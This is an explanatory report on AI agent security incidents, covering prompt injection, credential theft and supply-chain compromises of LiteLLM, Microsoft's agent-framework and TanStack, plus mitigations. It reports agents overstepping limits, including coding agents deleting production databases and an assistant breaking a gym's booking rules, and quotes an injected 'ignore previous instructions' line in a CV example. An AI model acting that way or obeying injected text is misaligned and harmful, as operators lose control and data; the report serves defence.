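# AI security incidents in production: supply chain attacks, hijacked credentials and agents that exceed their instructions

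## Agents, credentials and software supply chains

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. Companies let agents install software, hold access keys and change production systems, which are the live systems and data that a business or its customers depend on. This has led to security incidents since 2025. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on adopting agents. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, listed risks that include privilege escalation, in which a user or program obtains more access than anyone meant to give it.

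Many of the security problems behind these incidents are older than agents. Ordinary programs also leak keys, and attackers tampered with software packages long before language models could install them. Agents add a component that reads text from outside sources and acts on it, often with nobody watching each step.

### How an agent works through a task

The language model only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, often called a harness, sends it the user's request with a list of available tools. When the model's reply contains a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a command, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. Permissions determine what the tools can reach. An agent on a developer's laptop commonly runs under the developer's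 account, so it can open any file the developer can and use any key it finds.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) traces how an attack spreads through this loop. A hostile input alters the model's reasoning, which leads the agent to call a tool. The tool changes something in the outside world, and the agent then reads the changed state as new input. With a plain chatbot, many failures go no further than the generated text unless a person acts on it.

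A coding agent can end up running strangers' code on a developer's machine while carrying out an ordinary request. For example, a developer at an online shop might ask an agent to fix the invoice export, which fails whenever a customer's name contains an accent. The agent reads the bug report and the relevant source files, runs the export and finds that a text-handling library is out of date. It then runs an install command, which downloads the new version and several other packages that the library needs. In some cases, the downloaded code runs during installation.

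The agent needs a database to test the repair, so it opens the project's configuration file to find the password for the test copy. Developers often keep credentials together, so the agent may well also read the password for the live database and a key for the payment provider. When the tests pass, it uses the developer's token to upload the change to the shared code repository, and an automated system builds the new version and puts it on the live site. If the developer also asked it to confirm that the repair works, the agent may query the live database or restart the live service.

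The program that runs an agent can limit what the agent does. It can ask the user to approve each command, approve some commands automatically from an allowlist, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment with restricted access to files and the network. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists sandboxes and restricted tool permissions among an agent's core components. But these limits can have flaws. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes one in the coding tool Cursor. An attacker who tampered with the agent's environment could make a harmless-looking command on the allowlist run the attacker's code. The allowlist made the attack easier because commands on it needed no approval. In OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, the agent's own output could change the boundary of its sandbox.

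### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves the right to use a system. People mostly use passwords, while programs more often use API keys. An API is the interface through which one program uses another, and an API key is a long random string that a service issues once and the program sends with every request. Many API keys stay valid until somebody revokes them, which can take years.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one service access to another without sharing a password. When someone connects a chat assistant to the company's customer database, they approve the request on a consent screen, and the database service issues the assistant an access token, a string that grants access to whoever presents it. The token usually has a scope that limits what it allows. For example, it might permit reading contacts but not deleting them. Access tokens often expire within hours,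 but the assistant may also receive a refresh token that it can use to get new ones for much longer.

Short-lived tokens can also replace stored keys. An automated system proves its identity when it needs access and receives a token that works for a few minutes, so there is no permanent key in a file for an attacker to steal. This offers less protection against malware already running inside the system, which may be able to request its own token.

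Most credentials work for anyone who holds them, because the service checks only that the credential is valid, not who sent it. Requiring a code from the user's phone at login doesn't stop someone from using a stolen token, since the service issues the token after login. Stronger designs tie a token to a secret that never leaves one device and require a fresh signature with each request, but both the client and the service have to support them.

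The damage a thief can do with a stolen credential depends on its scope. An over-scoped token permits far more than its task requires, and agents can pass such tokens to one another. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handoff, the token leaks to another agent that should have little access. An attacker sends that agent a request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it.

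### From a package's author to a user's machine

Few programmers write everything their software needs. The outside packages, tools and build systems they use make up the software supply chain. Several parties handle a package before it reaches a user.

A package's developer keeps its source code in a repository. When the developer marks a new release, an automated build pipeline (often called CI/CD) tests the code, packs it into an archive and uploads the archive to a registry. The main public registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The upload requires a credential, traditionally a long-lived publishing token stored in the pipeline's settings. To install the package, a user or an agent runs a command. The package manager looks up the name, picks the newest version that the project's rules allow, and fetches it together with its dependencies and theirs, so a project that lists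 ten packages can easily install a hundred.

An attacker can break in at almost any point, whether by taking over the author's account, slipping a change into the source code, or tampering with a tool that the pipeline runs. A stolen publishing token is especially difficult for defenders because the thief can upload an archive directly without changing the public source code, so inspecting that code reveals nothing wrong.

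Two defenses, pinning and trusted publishing, will come up repeatedly. Pinning locks a dependency to an exact version or file hash (a fingerprint of the file's contents), so that new releases are not installed automatically. This gives others time to discover a bad release, but it also delays security fixes. Trusted publishing replaces the stored publishing token with a short-lived one, which the registry issues only to a verified build pipeline. This removes the secret most worth stealing, but a pipeline that an attacker already controls will still pass the check.

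Agents also have their own supply chains, which include skills and MCP servers. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that teaches an agent a task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that agent tools pose a danger that ordinary packages don't, because the model reads each tool's written description as trusted context. A malicious description can therefore steer the agent even if the tool's code is clean. Malicious code is also a problem. According to Help Net Security, the publisher of an MCP server called postmark-mcp released fifteen clean versions before adding a single line that sent data out.

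### Prompt injection and least privilege

In a prompt injection, an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. With an agent, the result can be worse than a bad score. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, mentions phishing emails with malicious prompts that lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

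David C's title compares this attack with an older one, in which somebody types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent the older attack by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they receive the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predict what comes next. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to instructions, or by marking which parts are data. Filters for known phrases are weaker, because an attacker can reword the request endlessly. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

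He therefore recommends limiting what a deceived model can do, with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. One rule he cites, from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model should have only a party's privileges while handling that party's text. The invoice repair above would break this rule if the bug report came from a member of the public, because the same agent read the report and held the keys to the live database.

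Willison also has a test for the risk of data theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. With a single injected prompt, an attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security summarizes it, allows an agent any two of them without human approval. The trifecta doesn't cover damage that requires no external communication, such as an agent wiping a database.

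Least privilege, a principle much older than AI, means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. For agents, Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* reports advice to issue permissions for one task and a limited time, keep agents' identities separate, and authorize each action individually. It also predicts that many organizations will struggle with this, since they have not managed it well even for their human staff. Human approval can also fail, because someone who must confirm dozens of commands an hour tends to stop reading them.

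### Three categories of incident

The cases that follow fall into three categories, according to what goes wrong first.

In cases of *poisoned software*, someone plants malicious code or instructions in a package, tool or skill, and the victim installs or runs it. In cases of *stolen or misused access*, an outsider obtains a working credential, or someone uses a credential for a purpose its owner never permitted. The remaining category is *agents that exceed their instructions*, in which an agent takes consequential actions that its operator did not authorize and did not stop in time. Below, "loss of control" refers to these cases. They can happen without an attacker. In April 2026, for example, a coding agent deleted a production database at the software company PocketOS.

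In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report of a milder incident involving an AI assistant and a gym's booking system. The assistant altered the system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. It did what its user asked, but by means the user had not approved, and it could not undo the change.

One category of incident often leads to another. In March 2026, attackers used a compromised setup of Trivy, a security scanner that software projects run in their build pipelines, to steal the publishing token of LiteLLM, a widely used AI package. They then used the token to upload two backdoored versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

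The categories correspond roughly to entries in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list that many security teams now use. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit community known for its rankings of software risks, released the list on 9 December 2025 after work by more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The names and numbers here follow the launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

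Poisoned software matches Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04), and stolen or misused access matches Identity & Privilege Abuse (ASI03). For agents that exceed their instructions, the nearest entry is Rogue Agents (ASI10), and Tool Misuse (ASI02) also applies when the agent does damage through a tool it was allowed to use. The fit with Rogue Agents is loose. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, describes rogue agents as compromised or malicious ones that act like insider threats, but his example is a 2025 incident at the coding service Replit in which an agent deleted a production database with no attacker present. Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) covers prompt injection that redirects an agent. It has no category of its own here because injected text can start more than one kind of incident. For example, the text can arrive inside a poisoned skill or cause an agent to reveal a key.

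According to Help Net Security, OWASP concludes from the Replit accident that companies whose agents act on production data can no longer leave AI safety and AI security to separate teams, because an attacker would exploit the same permissions that allowed the accident. This is persuasive for containment, but detection differs because a search for intruders will find none when an agent has made a mistake.

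All the cases concern harm in production systems, and a test counts only if it reached someone's real systems. This excludes some well-known items, including EchoLeak, the announcement's example of Agent Goal Hijack. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let a crafted email expose sensitive data without a click from the user. Qi and colleagues record it as a vulnerability that was reported and patched, so it is a demonstrated weakness rather than a realized harm (a consequence that a real party suffered).

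## LiteLLM, March 2026: malware in a widely used AI package

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives a program one interface to language models from many providers. A developer writes a request once, and LiteLLM translates it into the form that OpenAI, Google or another provider expects, so switching models takes little more than changing the model's name. People and automated systems install it about 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions that stole credentials from the machines they ran on.

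LiteLLM was a good target because many companies use it as a gateway, a server through which all their applications and agents reach the models. The gateway stores the API keys for every provider, so individual programs don't need their own. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out that one compromised gateway gives a thief more credentials than a typical application would. Researchers at the security company Sonatype, quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), say that an attacker who controls the gateway can collect the keys without breaking into any of the providers.

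### From a security scanner to a publishing token

The attack started with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. About three weeks before the main attack, someone exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's repository and stole an access token, as Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* (2026) describes. The workflow used a GitHub trigger that outsiders can set off by proposing a change to the code.

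Aqua disclosed that breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did so over a few days and did not revoke all the old ones at once. The company later said the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets as Aqua issued them.

On 19 March the attackers, a criminal group called TeamPCP, used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they also changed 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's GitHub Action, which many pipelines use to run the scanner. A tag is a label that a repository's owner can move from one piece of code to another, so pipelines that used a tag for an older version of the Action also received the malicious code. That code searched the build machine's memory and files for credentials and sent them to the attackers.

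TeamPCP used the stolen credentials quickly. From 20 March it republished dozens of npm packages with self-spreading malware. On 22 March it deployed a script that wiped machines in Kubernetes clusters if their time zone and language settings suggested that they were in Iran. (Kubernetes is a system for running programs across many machines.) The same day it defaced 44 of Aqua's internal repositories. On 23 March it compromised tools from Checkmarx, another security company, and LiteLLM was its next target.

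LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that let attackers get in through this check. The pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it installed a compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, so the scanner ran alongside the tools that published new releases. That environment also held long-lived publishing credentials, which any program running there could read. Snyk places the theft on GitHub's build service, but Dholakia and Jaff, who are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say that everything ran on CircleCI, a competing service.

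The scanner did not need a token that could publish LiteLLM. If the company had run the scan in a separate environment without that token, a malicious version of Trivy could still have read the source code, which was public anyway, but it could not have given the attackers a way to publish releases.

### The two malicious releases

TeamPCP uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. The public source code on GitHub contained no malware, and GitHub had no release matching either version.

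Both versions carried malware that collected credentials. In 1.82.7, the attackers hid it in the file that runs the gateway server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. A developer who used LiteLLM only as a library could install 1.82.7 without running the malware. Version 1.82.8 also contained a startup file that ran the malware whenever Python started, even if no program loaded LiteLLM.

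Normally, installing a Python package only copies files to disk, and the package's code runs later, when a program imports it. Startup files are an exception. Whenever Python starts, it looks in the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in .pth, before it runs any of the user's code. These files mainly tell Python about other folders that contain packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import", and that line can do anything a normal program can. A startup file from one package therefore runs in every Python program that uses the same folder, even if the program doesn't use that package. Code editors and package managers start Python in the background all the time, so a startup file usually runs soon after it is installed. Snyk notes that Python's maintainers had acknowledged the risk but not changed the behavior.

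FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* goes further and says that every installation of 1.82.8 with pip, Python's standard installer, executed the malware. This is probably a little too strong, because pip is itself a Python program and has already started when it writes the new file to disk. But the next Python process would run the malware, and on a build server that process often starts within seconds.

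Once running, the malware searched for:

- SSH keys, which give access to other machines
- credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services
- Kubernetes tokens and database passwords
- API keys in configuration files and environment variables
- the history of typed commands, which often contains passwords
- cryptocurrency wallets

Besides searching the disk, the malware requested the contents of Amazon's secret stores if the machine could reach them, so a company that kept its passwords out of local files could still lose them. It encrypted what it collected and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, registered the day before. It then installed a background service, described as "System Telemetry Service", that checked every five minutes for another program to download and run. On a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to read every secret and install the same backdoor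 on every machine.

### How a bug exposed the malware

Callum McMahon, a research scientist at the AI company FutureSearch, found the malware because it crashed his laptop. At 10:58 the coding tool Cursor started an MCP server on his machine. The server depended on LiteLLM, so the package manager fetched the newest version, which was six minutes old, without McMahon asking for it.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a bug in the malware. The startup file launched a new Python process to do the stealing, but that process also read the startup file and launched another, and so on. McMahon saw about 11,000 processes before he forced the laptop to shut down at 11:09, which happened to interrupt the malware while it was installing its backdoor.

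McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the conversation. The agent's early answers wrongly described the suspicious commands as a normal way for coding tools to run scripts, and attributed the problem to a runaway agent session, then to a Cursor update. McMahon kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the startup file and identified it as malware. At 11:58 it confirmed, with a fresh download in an isolated container, that PyPI was still serving the infected version. McMahon then emailed PyPI and LiteLLM, and the agent drafted a public warning that went online at 12:02.

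FutureSearch presents this case as evidence that AI tools let developers without security training raise the alarm. The claim seems right about speed, since the whole investigation took under an hour. But a developer who accepted the agent's first explanation would have rebooted and resumed work without discovering the malware.

TeamPCP tried to suppress the warning. At 12:44, 73 accounts buried the discussion on the GitHub bug report by posting 88 comments within 102 seconds. Many of these accounts had done the same during the Trivy attack. The attackers then closed the report from a LiteLLM maintainer's account they controlled. By then other users had also alerted PyPI, which received 13 reports in all and quarantined the package, stopping new installations. LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their keys, and PyPI lifted the quarantine at 15:27, after the malicious versions had been deleted.

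### How long the releases were online

Published figures for how long the malicious package was online range from 40 minutes to three hours. All count from the upload at 10:39, but they use different times for when PyPI quarantined the package. FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25, 46 minutes after the upload, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the package was online for about 40 minutes. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38, three hours after the upload. PyPI itself reports 2 hours and 32 minutes, so the quarantine began at about 13:11.

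PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine, and other evidence supports it. McMahon's test download succeeded at 11:58, after the supposed quarantine at 11:25. PyPI also says it received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58, the time of McMahon's email.

The difference matters for companies that search their records for infected machines. LiteLLM told users to check any installation up to 16:00, which is late enough to be safe. But the user-contributed scanning scripts on the same page covered only jobs that started before 12:44 by default, so they would have missed infections in the last half hour before the quarantine.

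The most widely quoted download count has the same problem, because it stops at 11:25. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in PyPI's public logs up to that time, including 32,464 of version 1.82.8. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the full period.

Neither number is a count of victims. Build systems often download the same package many times a day, and security scanners download packages to inspect them. Many people who installed 1.82.7 never ran the part that contained the malware. But a company that keeps a local copy of a package can infect many machines after a single download.

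FutureSearch also looked at the 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency. It found that 2,054 of them, or 88%, allowed at least one of the malicious versions:

| Version rule for LiteLLM | Packages | Allowed a malicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
| Maximum version, but too high to help | 383 | Yes |
| No rule | 283 | Yes |
| Exact safe version | 209 | No |
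| Maximum version low enough to help | 74 | No |

Library authors often leave the version range open on purpose, because users can't install two libraries together if they require different exact versions of LiteLLM. The 88% figure therefore doesn't measure how many developers were careless. It also counts packages rather than installations. PyPI estimated more directly what users did by comparing downloads during the attack with the normal rate, and concluded that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was newest.

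### Exposure and confirmed theft

Much larger numbers appeared in August 2026. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had exposed about 434,000 build pipelines and more than 2,500 organizations. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that another company, Hudson Rock, analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce.

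Corgea (2026), which sells code-security tools, compared the August reports and warned against reading too much into them. CloudSEK reconstructed who was exposed, but its totals do not show that attackers used every credential or that every organization had installed LiteLLM. A separate analysis by StepSecurity found 78,330 secrets from 2,186 organizations, but it covered 19 to 24 March, and the malicious LiteLLM versions existed only on 24 March. The security company SOCRadar thinks many of the organizations lost their data earlier, through Trivy. The headlines that attributed all 2,500 to LiteLLM therefore went beyond the evidence.

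The archive shows that credentials were taken from real machines. It is weaker evidence about any particular company on the list, because a company's domain can appear in files from a supplier's laptop, and some of the keys had probably expired.

There is firmer evidence that the attackers used some of what they stole, including LiteLLM's own publishing token. On 27 March, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for phone and messaging services. PyPI traces this attack to a token exposed through Trivy, too. The Telnyx malware ran whenever a program imported the package, and it downloaded its main component hidden inside a sound file. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine it. Akamai reports that Vect, a ransomware group, then announced a partnership with TeamPCP, which raised the prospect of extortion against companies whose credentials TeamPCP already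 held. Australian police have since charged two men they believe to be members of TeamPCP.

### The official Docker image, in March and in October

LiteLLM also distributes its gateway as a Docker image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Users of the official image were safe in March because LiteLLM builds it from a list of fixed versions and did not use the two malicious releases, and starting the image doesn't download LiteLLM again from PyPI. Companies that built their own image that day with an install command that didn't specify a LiteLLM version could have installed a malicious release.

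But pinning was only part of the reason. The attackers also apparently didn't replace the official Docker image in March, although they probably could have. Dholakia and Jaff say that the credentials for publishing Docker images were in the same exposed environment as the PyPI token.

On 21 October 2026, an attacker got malware into LiteLLM 1.107.0, which appeared on PyPI and as an official Docker image, including under the label "latest". The malware again used a Python startup file. The malicious version stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the Docker images were available for longer. The company had strengthened its release process after March and adopted trusted publishing, but LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that this time its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so the signature was genuine.

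Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, attributes the attack to an unrevoked key. In May LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but left the key active. In October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a token that controlled all of the company's GitHub repositories.

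The cloud security company Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000. It also saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials within hours to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals use such accounts to run models and leave the owner with the bill. Wiz's observations are direct evidence that credentials were stolen and used, which the August estimates mostly lack. However, as of 26 October, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach.

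### What installers can do

**Pinning with hashes** would have kept both March releases out of any project that had already fixed its versions. Projects usually do this with a lock file, which lists every package they install, including indirect dependencies, with a hash for each. The versions don't change until someone regenerates the file. PyPI stresses that version numbers without hashes aren't enough. Pinning to a version tag is also weak because attackers can move the tag to new code, as they did in the Trivy attack. A pipeline that had identified the Trivy Action by the hash of its code would have kept the old version.

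A hash doesn't show whether the file was safe to begin with. A developer who created a lock file at noon on 24 March would have recorded the hash of the malware, and every later check would have passed. Lock files also protect only the project that uses them. If the project is a library, other people who install it get whatever dependency versions its published rules allow. The main drawback is that someone has to review and update what may be hundreds of entries. If nobody does, the project will keep running old versions with known flaws.

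**A waiting period** makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age. PyPI gives three days as an example and recommends applying the rule to the whole machine to cover every installation. Three days would have been more than enough for LiteLLM in March, Telnyx, and the October release on PyPI, all of which were gone within four hours. A machine-wide rule would also have protected McMahon, whose tool fetched LiteLLM without his knowledge.

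A waiting period also delays urgent fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, exempt security updates by default, and PyPI advises companies to combine a waiting period with a scanner that finds vulnerable packages. Waiting also only works if somebody discovers the malware in the meantime. In March the public alarm came from a crash, and if everyone waited three days, there would be no early victims to notice one. But automated scanners can catch some malware without early victims. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a public record of the malware, shows that a scanner run by the Open Source Security Foundation flagged version 1.82.8 at 11:15, but PyPI didn't quarantine the package until almost two hours later.

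**An internal mirror** is a company's own copy of the registry. The company decides which packages to let in, and its machines install only from this copy. The protection comes from the checks and delays the company applies, so a mirror that copies every new release immediately adds almost none. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) says that Sonatype's automated tools blocked both March versions within seconds. Sonatype sells this kind of filter, so it has an interest in the claim, but the Open Source Security Foundation's early detection makes it plausible.

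Filters also miss malicious code. The GCVE record includes a report from Amazon's scanner, dated eight days after the October release, that found no code for stealing credentials in version 1.107.0. Mirrors take money and staff time to run, and developers may have to wait for approval before they can use a new package. A mirror that saved a malicious version before PyPI removed it can also prolong an attack, because it may keep serving that version until somebody deletes the copy.

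**Rotating secrets** (revoking each credential and issuing a new one) is necessary if the malware may have run, because deleting the package doesn't protect keys that were already stolen. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. Datadog Security Labs extends this to credentials the machine could have fetched from elsewhere, such as a central password store. It suggests starting with the credentials that can be used to publish code, enter build systems, read shared secrets or create new cloud machines.

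Replacing credentials is often the most disruptive of the four measures. Programs that still use an old key stop working when someone revokes it, so a company that replaces everything at once risks an outage. Replacing keys gradually lowers that risk but gives a thief time to steal the new ones, which Aqua thinks may have happened in early March. Many companies also don't have a complete list of which machines can reach which secrets, so they have to work this out during the emergency.

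It is safer to rebuild the machine from a clean copy before adding new keys, because if the backdoor is still there, the attackers can take those keys as well. If a build pipeline was affected, Datadog Security Labs recommends checking everything the pipeline has published since.

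## Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026: malware that requests new credentials

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. On 17 November 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of its official Python package, agent-framework, to PyPI. The malware copied stored credentials, as the LiteLLM malware had in March, and also tried to obtain new ones from Microsoft's cloud and from the build pipelines it ran in.

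### Two releases in 33 minutes

Version 1.26.1 appeared at 20:35 UTC, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes, and the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later. PyPI removed that version after about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. Quarantining a release doesn't revoke the credential used to upload it, so the attacker could still upload another.

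The agent-framework package mainly installs other packages, including the one that contains the framework's core. Both malicious versions still installed Microsoft's genuine core, so the framework worked normally. As in the LiteLLM attack, the malware used a Python startup file, so it ran whenever Python started. In the second version, the attacker restored a Microsoft file that the first version had altered and moved the malware into a new file, which made the change harder to spot.

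TechRadar estimates that the malicious versions were downloaded about 150 times, based on the package's average of 287 downloads an hour. At that rate, the total for the 39 minutes they were online would be about 190. Both figures are guesses. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* notes that the public download numbers cover the whole project, so they don't show how many people installed these two versions. A lock file made before the attack would have kept the clean version, although the same article says that lock files would not have helped.

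### Stored secrets and new tokens

The malware searched for environment variables whose names contained words such as TOKEN or SECRET. It also copied credential files for tools such as Git and Docker and read the environments of up to 300 other running programs.

The new tokens come from systems that avoid stored keys. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, an administrator can give a virtual machine a "managed identity" with permission to read a database, for example. Any program on that machine, including malware, can then request a token from an internal Azure address, and Azure issues one because the request comes from the right machine.

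Build pipelines have a similar arrangement, based on the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. A job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, can request a signed token from GitHub that identifies the job's repository and workflow. A cloud provider that trusts the workflow exchanges this token for temporary access. Version 1.26.1 tried to get tokens from Azure and from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service, and 1.26.2 added GitHub Actions. The targeted Azure services included Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys.

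The malware tried to obtain new credentials, but the security company StepSecurity, cited in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), says there is no confirmation that any service issued a token. The requests fail if the machine has no managed identity or the job lacks permission to ask for an identity token. A successful request gives the thief only the access that an administrator assigned to that machine or workflow.

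If a company finds the malware on a build server and replaces every stored password and key, any token the malware has already obtained will still work until it expires, because it doesn't depend on the old keys. If the startup file is still there, the malware will also request more tokens the next time Python starts. The attacker may already have used a token to create a separate account or key.

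Eric Paulsen, a field technology chief at the software company Coder, told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". StepSecurity recommends reviewing which identities can request tokens and what they may do, as well as replacing stored secrets. The attacker can request tokens only while the malware can run. The malware installed no separate backdoor, so removing its files and stopping its processes would end the requests.

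It also advises isolating an affected machine before anyone runs Python or pip on it again. This conflicts with the common advice, given in ENTER.CO's *agent-framework, el paquete de Microsoft en PyPI que robó credenciales*, to check the version with a pip command. Because pip is a Python program, the check itself could run the malware.

### Microsoft's account and the missing cause

Microsoft told The Register that it had made some repositories private while it investigated, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). The Agent Framework repository also went offline. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that at the end of November, Microsoft still couldn't say when the repository would reopen. The company told affected developers to rebuild their environments and replace all the credentials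 in them.

None of this explains how the attacker got permission to publish, and Help Net Security found no explanation in the security companies' reports. 24 Chasa's *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, a Bulgarian article that draws on The Register, blames unauthorized access to an administrator's account in Microsoft's GitHub organization. Infobae, which also draws on The Register, says only that researchers suspect someone got into an account that could publish the package. Unauthorized access to the administrator's account is therefore a possible but poorly supported cause. The Bulgarian headline also blames Chinese hackers, although the only Chinese attack in the article is a separate one on a university server.

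Microsoft had dealt with a similar attack in May. Someone uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, another Microsoft Python package, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity reports that Microsoft confirmed the compromise. The project's GitHub repository had no matching releases, and its publishing workflow had not run that day. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* concludes that the attacker used a stolen PyPI token.

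On 5 June, more than 70 Microsoft repositories went offline during another malware investigation. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* says the attacker apparently reused credentials stolen in May, which Microsoft had never replaced, but Techzine's *Microsoft investigates malware in GitHub repos* notes that Microsoft had not confirmed a connection. It isn't known whether an old credential also caused the November incident.

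### Mini Shai-Hulud and the TanStack infection

The agent-framework malware stole credentials but did not spread itself, whereas the malware in the Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, active in May, did both. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket dates the start of the campaign to 29 April and suspects TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM.

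This kind of malware, called a worm, uses each victim's publishing rights to reach the next victim. When a build server installs an infected package, the worm searches the server for credentials that can publish software. If it finds any, it adds itself to the victim's packages and publishes new versions. Other build servers install those versions, often automatically, and the process repeats. SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* describes this cycle in a later outbreak, in August, which started from one hijacked GitHub account and reached more than 1,280 packages within hours.

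The wave that began on 11 May hit more than 160 packages, according to Endor Labs, a software security company.

The best-documented victim is TanStack, a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. According to TanStack's postmortem, reposted by traeai, the attacker stole no npm tokens. TanStack used trusted publishing, so its pipeline didn't need a permanent publishing token.

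The attacker got a temporary one instead. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) describes a combination of three weaknesses:

1. As at Trivy, outsiders could start a workflow by proposing a change to the code. TanStack's used a GitHub trigger called pull_request_target, which runs with more privileges than an outsider's code should have.
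2. The attacker's code placed altered files in the build cache, a store of files that different workflows reuse to save time.
3. When the release workflow loaded those files, the attacker's code ran inside it and took the short-lived publishing token from the running job.

An outside researcher noticed the attack within 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*. By then the malware had reached other companies. At Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, the infection led to a ransom incident. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the incident affected only the company's GitHub environment and that nobody gained unauthorized access to customers' production systems.

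The malware also infected the devices of two OpenAI employees. Through those devices, the attacker entered some of the internal code repositories the employees could use and took a limited number of credentials, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). The company found no evidence that the attacker reached user data or production systems, or used the stolen credentials for anything else. This is OpenAI's own account, though it hired an outside forensics firm for the investigation.

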